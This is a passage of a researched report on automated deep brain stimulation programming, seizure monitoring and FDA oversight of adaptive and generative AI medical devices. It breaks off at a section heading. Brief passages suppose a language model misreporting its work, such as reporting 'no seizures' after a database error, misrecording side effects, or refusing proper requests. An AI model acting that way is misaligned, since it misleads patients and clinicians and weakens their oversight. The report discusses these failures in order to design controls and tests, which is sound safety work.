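Sarikhani, Ferleger and colleagues (2022), in *Automated deep brain stimulation programming with safety constraints for tremor suppression*, tested a fully automated search in 15 people with Parkinson's disease or essential tremor, another condition that causes shaking. Each round had five steps:

1. The software proposed a setting. It could choose among four contact arrangements and change the amplitude in steps of 0.2 volts. Frequency and pulse width stayed at the patient's usual values, though other studies have varied them.
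2. The implant stimulated at that setting for ten seconds to let the effect develop.
3. The patient did two short movement tasks wearing a smartwatch, which measured tremor, and rated any side effects from none to severe.
4. The software combined the tremor and the side effects into one score.
5. It updated its estimate of how this patient would respond to every setting, including untested ones, and chose the next.

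The score was the change in tremor, on a scale from 0 to 4, plus a penalty for side effects: 0 for none, 1 for mild, 4 for moderate and 5 for severe. Lower scores were better. A setting that reduced tremor by 2 points scored −1 with a mild side effect and +2 with a moderate one, which is worse than no stimulation. The search ended after five tests in a row without a meaningful improvement, or after 30 tests.

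The estimate in step 5 came from a *Gaussian process*, a statistical model that gives each setting a predicted score and a measure of uncertainty. The uncertainty is small near settings the patient has already tried and larger further away. *Bayesian optimisation* uses both numbers to choose the next test. One common rule picks the setting with the highest expected improvement:

EI = (*b* − *m*) Φ(*z*) + *s* φ(*z*), where *z* = (*b* − *m*)/*s*

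Here *b* is the best score so far, *m* is the predicted score and *s* is its standard deviation. Φ and φ are the cumulative probability and the density of the standard normal distribution.

Suppose lower scores are better and the best so far is −1.5. For a setting close to one already tested, the model predicts −1.6 with a standard deviation of 0.1, so the expected improvement is about 0.11. For a much stronger setting, it predicts −1.2 with a standard deviation of 0.8, so the expected improvement is about 0.19. The software therefore tries the stronger setting, despite the worse prediction, because the result could be much better than predicted, although it could equally be much worse.

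### Safe Bayesian optimisation

Sarikhani and colleagues dealt with this risk in two ways. For ten patients, a neurologist first found the highest tolerable amplitude for each contact arrangement, and the software searched below it. For seven patients, including two of those ten, the software had to find the limits itself.

It did this with *safe Bayesian optimisation*, which adds a model of the side effects. The software may test a setting only if a pessimistic prediction of their severity stays below a limit, in this case 3 ("severe"). For example, if the model predicts a severity of 1.2 with a standard deviation of 0.5, adding two standard deviations gives 2.2, so the software may test the setting. If the standard deviation is 1.0, the result is 3.2, and the software may not test the setting until tests of nearby settings have reduced the uncertainty.

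The search began at 1 volt and expanded from there. The team capped each expansion because their version of the algorithm expanded more aggressively than the original. With the simplest contact arrangements, the voltage limit could rise by at most 1 volt if the patient had felt nothing, by at most half a volt after a mild side effect, and not at all after a moderate or severe one.

Sui, Zhuang and colleagues (2018), in *Stagewise Safe Bayesian Optimization with Gaussian Processes*, describe an algorithm that first expands the range of settings it considers safe and then searches that range for the best one. They report that it worked safely and effectively in patients with spinal cord stimulators. A clinician could review the range before the search begins, which is harder when the software does both steps at once.

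"Safe" has a narrow meaning in these methods. *Bayesian Optimization with Safety Constraints* (2016), which applies the approach to robots, guarantees safety "with high probability" if the model's assumptions hold. One assumption is that similar settings have similar effects, which would be false for a patient whose side effects appear abruptly at 3.2 volts. In the tremor study, the formal limit excluded only severe side effects that the patient noticed during a short test.

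### Results in patients

The largest gains in the tremor study were in speed. The Bayesian search needed 15 to 18 tests, compared with an average of 25.2 for an earlier system that tested the amplitudes in order in a different group of patients.

*Modeling and optimizing deep brain stimulation to enhance gait in Parkinson's disease* (Fekri Azgomi, Louie and colleagues, 2025) came closer to what the Pennsylvania team has in mind. Three patients with experimental implants walked 200 steps at each setting without knowing which one was on. Sensors measured their speed, arm swing and step regularity, which the researchers combined into a walking index.

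| Study | Patients | What varied | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sarikhani and colleagues, limits set by a neurologist | 10 | Contacts, amplitude | 15.1 tests on average; 2 patients preferred the automated setting, 3 their usual one, 5 neither |
| Sarikhani and colleagues, limits found by software | 7 | Contacts, amplitude | 17.7 tests on average; 3 preferred the automated setting, 1 the usual one, 3 neither |
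| Louie and colleagues | 2 | Frequency | Same best frequency after 12 tests as after 30 or more |
| Fekri Azgomi and colleagues | 3 | Amplitude, frequency, pulse width | Walking index 18%, 2% and 8% better than at the usual setting |

In the tremor study, the automated settings controlled tremor about as well as the specialists' settings, although 15 patients are too few to rule out a modest difference. Two patients had worse tremor on the automated setting, probably because their tremor showed most in handwriting and drawing, which the session didn't test. All the patients had been using their implants for at least six months, so the study can't show how well the software would work for someone who has just had surgery.

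The walking study gives an idea of how much a patient's walking can worsen during a search. The lowest readings for the three patients were 0.47, 0.27 and 0.44 on an index where the usual setting scores about 1. The researchers deliberately included some settings that the model expected to be bad, but all of them were within the range that the patient's neurologist had defined as safe.

Evidence from other conditions is mixed. *Artificial intelligence in deep brain stimulation for movement disorders* reports that programming guided by machine learning reduced symptoms of dystonia, which causes involuntary muscle contractions, by 74.9%, compared with 63.3% for expert programming. *Feasibility and Effectiveness of Personalized Home‐Based Neurostimulation for Teachers Experiencing Work‐Related Rumination* tested weak stimulation through the scalp in 38 people, using settings chosen by a Bayesian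 algorithm. The stimulation was not clearly better than sham, but choosing settings efficiently can't help if the treatment itself is ineffective.

Software can also do some of the searching on a computer model of the brain, where bad settings can't harm a patient. *Deep brain stimulation of symptom-specific networks in Parkinson's disease* describes one such algorithm, which its developers capped at 4 milliamps per contact and 5 milliamps in total. In *Validation of automated image-guided programming in STN-DBS for Parkinson's disease*, Umemura, Mizuno and colleagues (2026) studied 13 patients to test software that picks settings from brain images, but they describe the clinical validity of such platforms as still unclear. A clinician would still have to try the suggested setting on the patient.

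### What the score leaves out

Louie and colleagues measured stiffness in the forearm with a robotic handle. The algorithm chose 155 pulses per second for one patient, the highest frequency that patient could tolerate, and 185 for the other, the highest tested. But when asked which settings they preferred, the patients gave answers that pointed to frequencies between 70 and 110, which gave most of the relief. The researchers suggest that the patients were considering effects the handle could not measure. High frequencies can make it harder to find words, and only the patient may notice a change of mood.

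This is a good argument for asking patients, as the Pennsylvania team plans to do. Louie and colleagues asked patients to compare settings instead of rating them, because people are better at choosing between two options than at giving one a number. Their model also allowed for inconsistent answers. They assumed that if setting A is truly better than setting B by an amount *d*, measured in units of the noise in each judgement, the patient will choose A with probability Φ(*d*/√2). With *d* = 1 that is about 76%, so the model allows for a "wrong" answer about one time in four and does not rely too heavily on any single reply.

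*Adaptive neuromodulation dialogues* compares this method to trying on glasses, and notes that the results are hard to reproduce because patients' needs change. A more awkward problem is that brain stimulation can change the mood of the person giving the answers. A patient who feels unusually confident may praise the setting that is making them reckless. A relative or clinician might notice the recklessness, but an algorithm that learns only from the patient's answers would count the setting as a success.

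Software can also misjudge a setting if it moves on before the effects appear. The wait before each test was ten seconds in the tremor study and four minutes in Louie and colleagues' study. *Principles of Physiologic Closed-Loop Controllers in Neuromodulation* (Marks, van Rheede and colleagues, 2026) notes that benefits in depression or epilepsy may take weeks or months to appear. If a setting makes a patient dizzy after five minutes and the software has already moved on, it will attribute the dizziness to the new setting and keep the old one on its safe list.

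### Stimulation timed to each step

Some adaptive stimulators do not have to experiment. In June 2026, researchers at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF) published a study in *Nature Medicine* of an implant that changes its stimulation with every step the patient takes. *Brain Stimulation That Adapts to Parkinson's Patients' Every Step* (Krigel, 2026) describes the study as the first demonstration that a brain implant can detect the signals linked to each step and respond within fractions of a second.

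The researchers recorded brain activity while each of five patients walked, and used machine learning to find the signals that best tracked that person's steps. The signals differed between patients in frequency and location. The researchers then programmed the implant to recognise these signals without an outside computer. According to *Proceedings of the 13th annual deep brain stimulation think tank*, the implant briefly changes the current while the leg on the opposite side of the body swings forward. Walking became more regular and symmetrical, and in a double-blind comparison the patients fell less than with continuous stimulation.

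Five patients is a very small sample for a result about falls. The senior author, Doris Wang, told NeurologyLive's *Step by Step* (2026) that the work is still at an early stage and needs a larger blinded trial, longer follow-up and evidence that the system stays reliable outside the clinic.

The researchers report that most of the learning took place before the implant began to adjust itself. The implant then reacts to the patient's steps, much as BrainSense reacts to slower brain rhythms. It does not try out new settings, which removes the risk of experimenting, but it can still mistake one part of a step for another. Nobody could intervene quickly enough to correct a single mistimed change, so the limits on the current have to be built into the implant.

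### What a charge limit can prevent

One such limit protects the tissue around the electrode. The charge in a pulse is its current multiplied by its duration, so a pulse of 3 milliamps lasting 60 microseconds carries

0.003 A × 0.00006 s = 0.00000018 coulombs, or 0.18 microcoulombs

The pulse delivers 0.18 microcoulombs through a contact with an area of 0.06 square centimetres, so its charge density is 0.18 / 0.06 = 3 microcoulombs per square centimetre. A commonly cited limit for deep brain stimulation is 30 microcoulombs per square centimetre, ten times this density. The limit is a rule of thumb, because the risk of damage also depends on other factors, such as the size of the electrode.

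Software can and should check this sum before every change, but the limit allows far more current than most patients could tolerate. At a pulse width of 60 microseconds, BrainSense's hardware maximum of 25.5 milliamps would pass, with a density of 25.5, whereas clinicians capped the current at about 3 milliamps on average.

The strongest pulses in the walking study, 5.5 milliamps for 90 microseconds, would come to about 8 on a contact of this size, so every setting that made those patients walk badly would have passed. The calculation doesn't include frequency, so 185 pulses a second passes as easily as the 70 to 110 that Louie's patients preferred. A charge limit helps prevent tissue damage, but it can't detect a setting that causes falls, low mood or the impulsive behaviour that doctors have seen in some patients with deep brain stimulation.

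### Bounds, small steps and a way back

Clinicians have to protect against those effects by setting limits for each patient. In 2023 the FDA published guidance on *physiologic closed-loop control*, in which a device measures the body and automatically adjusts the energy or drug it delivers. Marks and colleagues apply the guidance to stimulators. They describe the clinician setting the range of stimulation and the basic rules, and the device making changes within them. The clinician remains responsible for checking how the device behaves.

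The framework's definition refers to feedback from a sensor that measures the body. The smartwatch in the tremor study fits this well, but a patient's answer to a chatbot may not. The Pennsylvania system might therefore fit the framework only once it includes the movement sensors that the team has suggested.

Limits on the size of each step help keep side effects mild and their causes clear. If the software moves from 2.0 to 2.2 volts and the patient feels tingling in the face, the effect is likely to be mild and the cause is obvious, which would not be the case after a jump from 2.0 to 4.0 volts. Small steps can still add up to a large change, so a device also needs limits on the range. NeuroPace's epilepsy implant limits repetition as well. It delivers at most five rounds of stimulation for one detected event, and a clinician can cap the number of episodes in a day.

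The device also needs a setting to return to when something goes wrong. Marks and colleagues recommend defining in advance which faults should stop the automatic mode and what has to happen before it can restart. A loose wire or an implausible brain signal might be enough to stop it. For Parkinson's disease, the fallback is usually constant stimulation at a level the patient is known to tolerate. Switching stimulation off may be less safe, because the symptoms come back. Serious faults in NeuroPace's implant, by contrast, suspend treatment, and patients can also pause it by holding a magnet over the device.

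Besides the risk that people stop checking, the FDA guidance warns that clinicians may lose skills they no longer practise. This matters for programming because a clinician may have to find a setting by hand if the software cannot be used.

### If a language model proposed the settings

In the Pennsylvania team's outline, a search algorithm would explore the settings and the language model would presumably handle the conversation. A developer could also let the language model propose the settings itself. Some of the controls would survive that change better than others:

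| Control | Would it still hold? |
|---|---|
| Clinician's minimum and maximum | Yes, if separate code enforces them and the model can't edit them |
| Charge limit | Yes, on the same condition |
| Fixed limit on step size | Yes, on the same condition |
| Step limit that depends on side effects | Only if the software records the side effects correctly |
| Safe Bayesian optimisation | Only if the software checks every proposal against the safe region, and the side effects behind that region are correct |
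| Return to a safe setting | Yes, if a sensor, a timer or a button triggers it; not reliably if the model has to recognise the problem |
| Clinician's review | Partly, because a fluent explanation may make a poor proposal look reasonable |

The controls that remain effective are those that work the same way regardless of what proposes the setting. They resemble UpDoc's fixed dosing rule and, like it, can fail when their input is wrong.

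Suppose a patient is at 2 volts, the highest level tried so far, and says that their legs feel "a bit funny". If the language model records this as no side effect, the step limit from the tremor study lets the software go as high as 3 volts. If it records a mild side effect, the limit is 2.5 volts, and if it records a moderate one, the limit is 2. The step limit works correctly in all three cases, but the maximum voltage depends on how the model interprets one vague phrase. The tremor study avoided this by recording side effects in a form with fixed categories. A conversational device could do the same by showing the patient four buttons before each increase.

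Limits on range and step size also don't restrict how long a setting stays in use. A language model could leave a patient for days on a setting that is within those limits but makes them unsteady, especially if the patient likes how it feels. A timer could return the implant to the last setting a clinician approved unless someone other than the patient has checked the new one.

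## Testing a device before release

A maker can test a timer, a current limit or UpDoc's dosing rule almost completely, because each has a known range of inputs and one correct response. A language model that talks to patients is much harder to test. If patients could pick any ten words from a vocabulary of 1,000, there would be 10³⁰ possible messages. Most would be nonsense, but there would still be far too many sensible ones to try. RAPS reports that the FDA doubts whether testing a representative sample of inputs and outputs is practical for such devices.

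A language model can give different replies to the same question. If a model gives a dangerous answer to a question one time in 100, a tester who asks that question ten times still has about a 90% chance of seeing only safe answers.

Even a thorough test applies only to the version tested. The Pennsylvania detector could retrain every three hours, so as many as 38 versions could have been used on a patient who stayed the median 4.85 days.

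### The FDA's discussion paper

On 18 August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper on how it might evaluate generative AI devices, with 26 questions for the public. The paper is not guidance, even in draft. According to the FDA, it does not set out what evidence the agency expects in future applications, and it leaves open whether the agency would need new legal powers.

According to Covington, formal policy could be months or years away. The FDA's 2019 discussion paper on adaptive AI led to an action plan in 2021, and the main guidance came years later. A maker who follows the 2026 paper today therefore cannot be sure that the FDA will accept the results.

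The paper's two risk axes are how independently a function acts and how much harm a wrong output could do. The first axis has four levels:

1. information that does not direct anyone to act, such as a score for heart disease risk
2. information that directs action, such as telling a patient to go to an emergency department
3. action under a clinician's supervision
4. fully autonomous action

The second axis runs from limited to severe. In the FDA's examples, as Innolitics describes them, software that suggests hydrocortisone for poison ivy ranks low and software that advises a patient how to adjust basal insulin ranks high, though both only give information. Among software that acts on its own, prescribing antibiotics for confirmed strep throat ranks below starting clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke.

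The difference between informing and directing is one of degree. Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026) explains that an output can become more directive as it gets more specific or personal, even if it avoids words like "should". Adding "talk to your doctor" may not change that. The FDA is also considering whether to rank a function higher when patients use it, because they may be less able than clinicians to spot a mistake.

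*Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) compares the axes with ISO 14971, the international standard for managing device risks, which combines the probability of harm with its severity. A more independent device has less oversight, so its wrong outputs are more likely to cause harm. But neither axis measures how often a device is wrong, so a device that is wrong one time in ten could occupy the same place on the grid as one that is wrong one time in 10,000.

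The FDA has not placed the Pennsylvania system, UpDoc or automatic stimulation on its axes. The placements below are the author's own:

| Function | How independently it acts | Harm from a wrong output |
|---|---|---|
| Pennsylvania app answers a question about last night's seizures | Information | Moderate, because the patient can't check the EEG |
| Pennsylvania seizure alert, in hospital | Between information and directing action | Limited, because staff are watching |
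| The same alert, at home | Directing action, if a carer relies on it | Severe, if it misses a convulsive seizure |
| UpDoc dose instruction | Directing action, within a clinician's plan | Severe, if too much insulin causes hypoglycaemia |
| Software proposes a stimulation setting and a clinician accepts it | Action under supervision | Serious, but a clinician can stop a bad setting |
| Software changes stimulation during a walk | Close to fully autonomous | Severe, if the patient falls |

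The seizure alert's position on the two axes changes when the patient goes home, even if the software stays the same. The FDA's own example places advice on basal insulin, such as UpDoc's, high, yet the agency cleared UpDoc without a clinical study. UpDoc's fixed rule and dose limits make a wrong dose less likely, but they would not lower its position much on either axis. Strictly, the paper covers only generative functions, so it would apply to the conversation in these products but not to the seizure detector or the dosing rule.

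The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) objects that neither makers nor FDA reviewers have a consistent basis for placing a device in the grid, and asks for worked examples. The Chamber also worries that makers will design around the category boundaries instead of the actual risk. It represents device makers and AI companies, which would benefit from lighter requirements, but the seizure alert suggests that its objection has merit, because "You may be having a seizure" is information that is meant to make someone act. Covington adds that the FDA doesn't specify how much evidence each part of the grid requires, or how the grid relates to device classes I to III.

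### Ten benchmark elements

Before release, the FDA would want two kinds of evidence, benchmarking and clinical confirmation. *Benchmarking* means running the device on a prepared set of questions and cases outside patient care. The agency took the idea from the way doctors qualify. Examiners can't test a medical student on every possible case, so they test a range of skills, and supervisors then watch the student at work.

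Innolitics lists ten elements from the paper, and a maker would choose among them according to the device's use and risk. The examples in the last column are illustrative and do not come from the FDA.

| Group | Element | What testers would look for | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | Recognising emergencies | Late or needless escalation; too much reassurance | A patient reveals over several messages that a seizure hasn't stopped |
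| Safety | Staying within scope | Manipulation; gradual drift; refusing proper requests | A mood survey turns into therapy |
| Safety | Admitting uncertainty | False confidence | A patient asks about hours when the electrodes were loose |
| Clinical proficiency | Clinical knowledge | Outdated guidelines; missed drug interactions | A patient asks about taking a new antibiotic with seizure medication |
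| Clinical proficiency | Gathering information | Missing follow-up questions; settling on an answer too early | A patient says their legs feel "a bit funny" |
| Clinical proficiency | Handling numbers | Errors in doses or units; implausible values | A patient gives a glucose reading in mmol/L instead of mg/dL |
| Clinical proficiency | Communication | Unclear or coercive language; encouraging too much trust | The app explains that an alarm may be false |
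| Generalisability | Robustness | Different answers on repeated runs, in other wordings or in long chats | The same question in 20 wordings, 50 times each |
| Generalisability | Performance across groups | Worse results for some accents, dialects or reading levels | Spoken glucose readings in several accents |
| Agents | Carrying out tasks | Unsafe plans; unnoticed software errors; irreversible steps without a human check | The seizure database returns an error and the agent must not report "no seizures" |

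The maker would run these tests on the finished device and, according to Hall Render, would set the scoring rules and pass marks in advance. The Pennsylvania team adjusted its alert thresholds during the study, which is sensible for a prototype. If a maker could do the same in a test meant to support an application, it could keep adjusting until the device passed by chance.

Grading thousands of free-text replies by hand is slow. Innolitics, a consultancy, reports that the FDA would consider a language model as the grader if it met the same standard of independence as a human expert. Innolitics sells help with such systems and is enthusiastic about them. Rare errors are a problem for any automated grader. Suppose 10 of 10,000 replies are unsafe. A grader that catches 80% of unsafe replies and wrongly flags 0.5% of safe ones would flag 8 unsafe replies and about 50 safe ones. People would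 have to check all the flagged replies and a sample of the rest to estimate how many unsafe ones the grader missed.

### Do benchmark scores predict performance with patients?

Public benchmarks have known weaknesses. The answers may be in a model's training data, or the leading models may all score so highly that the test no longer distinguishes between them. An FDA summary of an advisory committee meeting on generative AI records similar concerns about overfitting to standard datasets.

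Medical exam questions also present the relevant facts already organized. *Evaluating large language models for diagnostic reasoning from unstructured clinical narratives* argues that such tests oversimplify clinical decisions, which often depend on picking out important details from a patient's everyday language. This is especially true in epilepsy, where clinicians routinely rely on what patients and witnesses remember.

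The most direct evidence for testing devices with real users comes from *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, a randomised study with about 1,300 people. Working alone, the language models identified a relevant condition in 94.9% of the written cases. People who used the same models did so in fewer than 34.5%, no better than the control group. Neither standard benchmarks nor simulated patients predicted this gap. Newer models may do better, but higher exam scores don't fix part of the problem, which was that people left out important details or did not act on a correct suggestion.

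A single score can also hide where a conversation went wrong. *Automatic Replication of LLM Mistakes in Medical Conversations* (2025) accepts that one score per conversation can fairly measure overall competence, but notes that developers need to know which reply contained the error. This matters even more for a device with a memory, because a mistake in the second message could end up in the patient's notes and affect replies months later.

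*Modern generative large language models in epilepsy care* (Ge, Sun and Wang, 2026) covers the literature up to May 2026 and describes the evidence on language models in epilepsy as fragmented and the models' safe clinical role as uncertain. A maker therefore can't assume that a high benchmark score means a device will work well for patients with seizures.

The FDA's answer is *clinical confirmation*, which tests the device in real or realistic conditions. There are five forms, in rising order of rigour and patient exposure. They could test how well UpDoc's software records a spoken glucose reading:

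1. **Retrospective evaluation.** The maker runs the software on real inputs collected earlier, such as recordings of patients reading out their results.
2. **Shadow deployment.** The software runs during ordinary care, but nobody uses its output. Patients could say each reading aloud and also type it, with only the typed number affecting the dose.
3. **Standardised patient interactions.** Trained actors play patients. One might say "one-eighty" with a television on in the background, or mention feeling shaky in passing.
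4. **Clinician adjudication.** Clinicians judge the software's handling of real cases, in some designs without knowing which answers came from the software.
5. **Prospective study.** Patients use the device and researchers follow what happens. A randomised trial could compare speaking with typing under the same dosing rule, which the Stanford trial did not do.

Not every device would need a prospective study. The law firm WSGR notes that the FDA is also asking whether to compare some devices with the care patients would otherwise get, which may be no care at all. That comparison would favour an imperfect seizure monitor for someone who sleeps alone. It would help UpDoc less, because patients can already type their readings into a similar product.

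### What small samples can prove

Lenz considers the five forms reasonable, with precedents among other devices, and expects the main difficulty to be choosing sample sizes. In the Pennsylvania study, for example, the data agent completed 35 of 38 tasks, but an agent with a true success rate of 85% could easily do that well by chance. Wilson's method, a standard way to calculate the uncertainty, gives a 95% confidence interval of about 79% to 97%. At the bottom of that range, the agent would fail about one request in five.

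When a test finds no failures at all, the calculation is simpler. If each message has a probability *p* of being unsafe, the chance of seeing none in *n* independent messages is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The largest *p* that still leaves a 5% chance of a clean result is

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*

The Pennsylvania reviewers found no unsafe messages among 908 from the language model, which gives an upper bound of about 0.33% on the rate of unsafe messages. The model sent each patient about 14 messages a day in the study, so a rate of 0.33% would mean one unsafe message per patient about every three weeks.

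| What was counted | Result | True rates compatible with the result |
|---|---|---|
| Data agent: tasks completed | 35 of 38 | 79% to 97% |
| Router: messages sent to the right place | 70 of 78 | 81% to 95% |
| EpiWatch: convulsive seizures caught | 46 of 47 | 89% to 99.6% |
| Language model: unsafe messages | 0 of 908 | Up to 0.33% |
| Invented example: one patient's seizures caught | 2 of 2 | 22% or more |

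These figures assume that every message or seizure is an independent test, which is too generous. The 908 messages came from conversations with only 13 people. If a patient is in despair, or likes to push the model off topic, many of that patient's messages carry extra risk. Statisticians allow for this by shrinking the sample:

effective sample = *n* / [1 + (*m* − 1)ρ]

Here *m* is the average number of messages per patient, about 70, and ρ measures how alike one patient's messages are, from 0 to 1. With a modest ρ of 0.05, the 908 messages provide about as much information as 204 independent ones. The upper bound rises to about 1.5%, or one unsafe message every five days. Nobody has measured ρ for these conversations. At the extreme, if risk depends entirely on the patient, the study is a sample of 13 patients with no failures, and up to 21% of patients could be at risk.

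To show that fewer than one message in 10,000 is unsafe, a maker would need about 30,000 independent messages without a failure, or roughly what 70 patients would receive in a month. The maker could collect that many replies to benchmark questions in an afternoon. This would measure the failure rate on those questions very precisely, but patients may ask different ones.

Some safeguards can be tested only when something fails. No unsafe replies reached the Pennsylvania filter during the study, so testers could write some and run them through it. If they tried 59 and the filter blocked them all, they could be 95% confident that it blocks at least 95% of replies like those.

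### Pass marks for answers that vary

A test also needs a pass mark, which Lenz says makers normally derive from written requirements for what the device must do. Lenz's main objection to the FDA's paper is that the agency does not discuss how to write such requirements when the outputs vary. Lenz thinks this question should come before the choice of test methods.

As a partial answer, the FDA suggests comparing a device with a panel of qualified clinicians or with "a median clinician in practice", according to DHInsights' *FDA floats “board exam” model for regulating GenAI medical devices* (2026). This could work for a task that clinicians already do, such as deciding whether a symptom needs emergency care. It doesn't help much with the Pennsylvania data agent, because no clinician answers text messages about a patient's EEG in nine seconds. An average can also hide bizarre errors, because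 a model could match the median clinician overall and still, once in a thousand cases, make a mistake that no clinician would.

Another approach is to write requirements for the content of a reply and leave the wording free. For example, if a seizure monitor's electrodes came loose at 2 a.m. and the patient asks about the night, the reply must state that recording stopped at 2 a.m. and must not claim that the rest of the night was free of seizures. If the device answers 300 times without breaking either rule, its failure rate on that question is probably below 1%. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce similarly argues for testing specific tasks instead of a general "competency", a term that might make software sound more human than it is.

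A maker can sometimes set the pass mark for a test based on how much harm is tolerable. Suppose clinicians would tolerate at most one unnoticed misrecorded glucose reading per patient per year. With one reading a day, that is an error rate of 1 in 365. To demonstrate it, the software would have to record about 1,100 spoken readings in a row correctly, which is quite feasible.

So variation in wording is manageable. It is harder to decide which questions represent what patients will ask and whether one misrecorded reading a year is acceptable, and the FDA's paper doesn't resolve either issue.

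### Testing the updating procedure

If a device retrains itself for each patient, every version needs its own test, but one patient rarely provides enough data. A detector would have to catch 14 seizures in a row to show with 95% confidence that it catches at least 80% of a patient's seizures. The Pennsylvania patients had a median of two seizures after joining the study.

A manufacturer can instead test the procedure that produces the versions. Makers of sterile devices similarly validate their sterilising process, because they can't check every sealed packet without opening it. For a seizure monitor, the procedure starts with a detector, a patient's EEG and the patient's answers, and ends with either a new detector or a decision to keep the old one.

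A tester would run this process for many patients, compare the old and new detectors on later EEG that experts have labelled, and count the patients whose detector got clearly worse. If none of 59 patients had a worse detector, the true share of such patients is probably below 5%. If none of 13 did, the share could still be as high as 21%. In the Pennsylvania analysis of answers from the app, false alarms rose for one or two of six patients, so the true share could be anywhere from about 3% to 70%.

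#### Replay and simulated patients

The main limitation of the Pennsylvania replay is that every answer was a reply to the original detector. A simulated patient could partly remove this limitation. The tester starts with a recording in which experts have marked the seizures. Whenever the current version of the detector raises an alert, a program answers in the patient's place. After three simulated hours the detector retrains, and its new alerts determine what the program is asked next. This would show whether a detector that stops noticing one kind of seizure ever recovers.

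The program's answers can copy the habits of real people. One simulated patient might report every seizure and another only 37%, like the woman whose implant detected 3,122 seizures. The long recordings from electrodes under the skin would allow tests over months instead of days. But a simulated patient won't get bored or start dismissing alerts unread unless someone programs it to. According to WSGR, the FDA is asking how makers should account for such differences between simulated and real data.

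Simulated patients matter even more for stimulation settings, where replay doesn't work. A fair test should include virtual patients who don't fit the search algorithm's assumptions, such as one whose side effects begin abruptly at 3.2 volts. The tester could then see how far past 3.2 volts the search goes.

#### Deliberately wrong labels

Testers should also feed the procedure wrong answers on purpose, increasing their number until the detector's sensitivity falls below the pass mark. The pattern of the errors also matters. If a patient denies one in five seizures at random, the detector still gets correct examples of each type, but if the patient denies every seizure that causes amnesia, it learns to treat that whole type as normal.

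Such a test could challenge the Pennsylvania program's own check, which skips an update if the AUROC on the patient's labels is below 0.5. The following results are predictions from the published description:

| Wrong answers | Would the score fall below 0.5? |
|---|---|
| The patient presses the seizure button at random times | About half the time, since the score would be close to 0.5 |
| The patient mixes up "yes" and "no" in the app | Probably not, because the app asks only about events that the detector already scored highly |
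| The patient denies all seizures of one type | Almost certainly not |
| The patient answers "no" to everything | The program can't calculate a score |

The invented patient with eight seizures in four days shows why denying one type of seizure would go unnoticed. About 35 seizure windows had the wrong label. The program checks the detector on 15% of the data, or about 6,450 windows. Even if all 35 mislabeled windows were in that 15%, they could lower the AUROC by only about 35/6,450, or 0.005.

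The same method works for a language model that writes its own notes. Testers could load it with three months of notes, some of them false, and repeat the safety questions it answered correctly on the first day. The model should still recognise a description of a convulsive seizure, even if a note records a shaking arm as a harmless tremor.

#### Hidden trial runs

In a shadow deployment, the original detector would keep sending alerts while the retrained one ran alongside it without sending any. Experts would compare both detectors' results with the EEG. This tests the whole system under live conditions, including lost connections, loose electrodes and delays that a cleaned recording may not contain.

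A hidden run has the same limitation as replay, because patients would still answer the original detector's alerts. The app could reduce this problem by also asking patients, without raising an alarm, about events that only the retrained detector had flagged. For stimulation, a hidden run can show whether the software would have chosen a setting outside the clinician's limits, but not how the patient would have felt at a setting that was never switched on.

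At some point, patients have to receive alerts from a retrained detector. An epilepsy ward would be a sensible place to start. The original detector could run silently, and the software could switch back to it if the retrained one missed a seizure that staff had seen.

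## Authorising changes before they are made

A retrained detector could pass all of these tests, and its maker might still need the FDA's permission before releasing it. Asking each time works for a device that changes once a year, but not for one that can retrain every three hours. Since December 2022, US law has explicitly allowed makers to ask once, in advance, for permission to make a set of planned changes.

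### When a change needs a new application

The maker of a cleared device needs a new 510(k) for a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, or for a major change to the intended use. The threshold is lower for an approved device, whose maker generally needs a supplement to the original application for any change that affects safety or effectiveness. Makers document smaller changes in their own quality records, and those with approved devices also report them to the FDA periodically.

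Unlike changing the colour of a menu in the Pennsylvania app, retraining the detector would not be a small change, because it can alter which seizures the device detects. With an update every three hours, one patient's detector could need 2,920 applications for authorisation a year.

A *predetermined change control plan* (PCCP) avoids this. The maker submits the plan with the device, and the FDA reviews them together. After authorisation, the maker can introduce any change in the plan without a new application, as long as it follows the plan's methods.

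The FDA can authorise changes in advance under section 515C of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, which Congress added in December 2022. According to Covington, the FDA had authorised some plans for such changes as early as 2020, before it had explicit authority to do so. *Approaches for managing changes for AI-enabled devices*, a set of FDA slides (Paulsen, 2024), explains that the section covers every kind of device, not only those with AI.

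The changes must keep the device within its intended use, and a cleared device must remain substantially equivalent to its predicate. Paulsen adds that the device must be safe and effective without any of the planned changes, which matters a great deal for devices that learn. If false alarms made the original Pennsylvania detector unacceptable, its maker couldn't get it authorised by promising that it would improve with use.

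If a maker departs from the plan, the FDA would generally consider the device "adulterated and misbranded", which makes it illegal to sell and allows the agency to seize it or go to court.

### The three parts of a plan

The FDA explains what it expects in its *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), which is final guidance but not legally binding. According to National Law Review's *FDA Final Guidance on PCCP* (2025), the agency issued an earlier version on 4 December 2024 and the current one on 18 August 2025.

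The *description of modifications* lists each planned change and how the device should perform afterwards. The FDA recommends a limited number of changes, each specific enough for the maker to test, so "improve the algorithm" would be too vague.

The *modification protocol* sets out how the maker will collect data, retrain the model, test the result and release it. The maker sets the pass marks in advance. If a new version fails for a reason related to the plan, the maker must record the failure and must not release that version.

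Tests should compare each new version with both the original device and the version it would replace. If a plan allowed a loss of two percentage points in sensitivity at each update, measured only against the previous version, a detector that started at 83% could pass every test and still fall to 63% after ten updates. The second update would fail a comparison with the original, because the total loss would be four points.

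The *impact assessment* weighs the benefits and risks of each change, first alone and then in combination. For example, a maker might plan to retrain a detector and make the phone's filter stricter. If each change alone kept 90% of the seizure alerts patients get now, the two together might keep only 81%.

One of the FDA's hypothetical examples resembles the Pennsylvania case. A hospital monitor sounds an alarm when a patient becomes unstable, and its maker plans to retrain the model to reduce false alarms. The plan requires a significant fall in false alarms and allows sensitivity to drop by no more than a set margin. The maker can put a version that meets both conditions straight into use.

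In a variation on this example, the maker finds that the retrained model can also predict instability before it begins, and wants to advertise this. The maker must submit a new application, because the plan had no methods for testing predictions. An epilepsy monitor that first detected seizures and later learned to forecast them would need a new application for the same reason, however accurate its forecasts were.

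### Automatic updates and local changes

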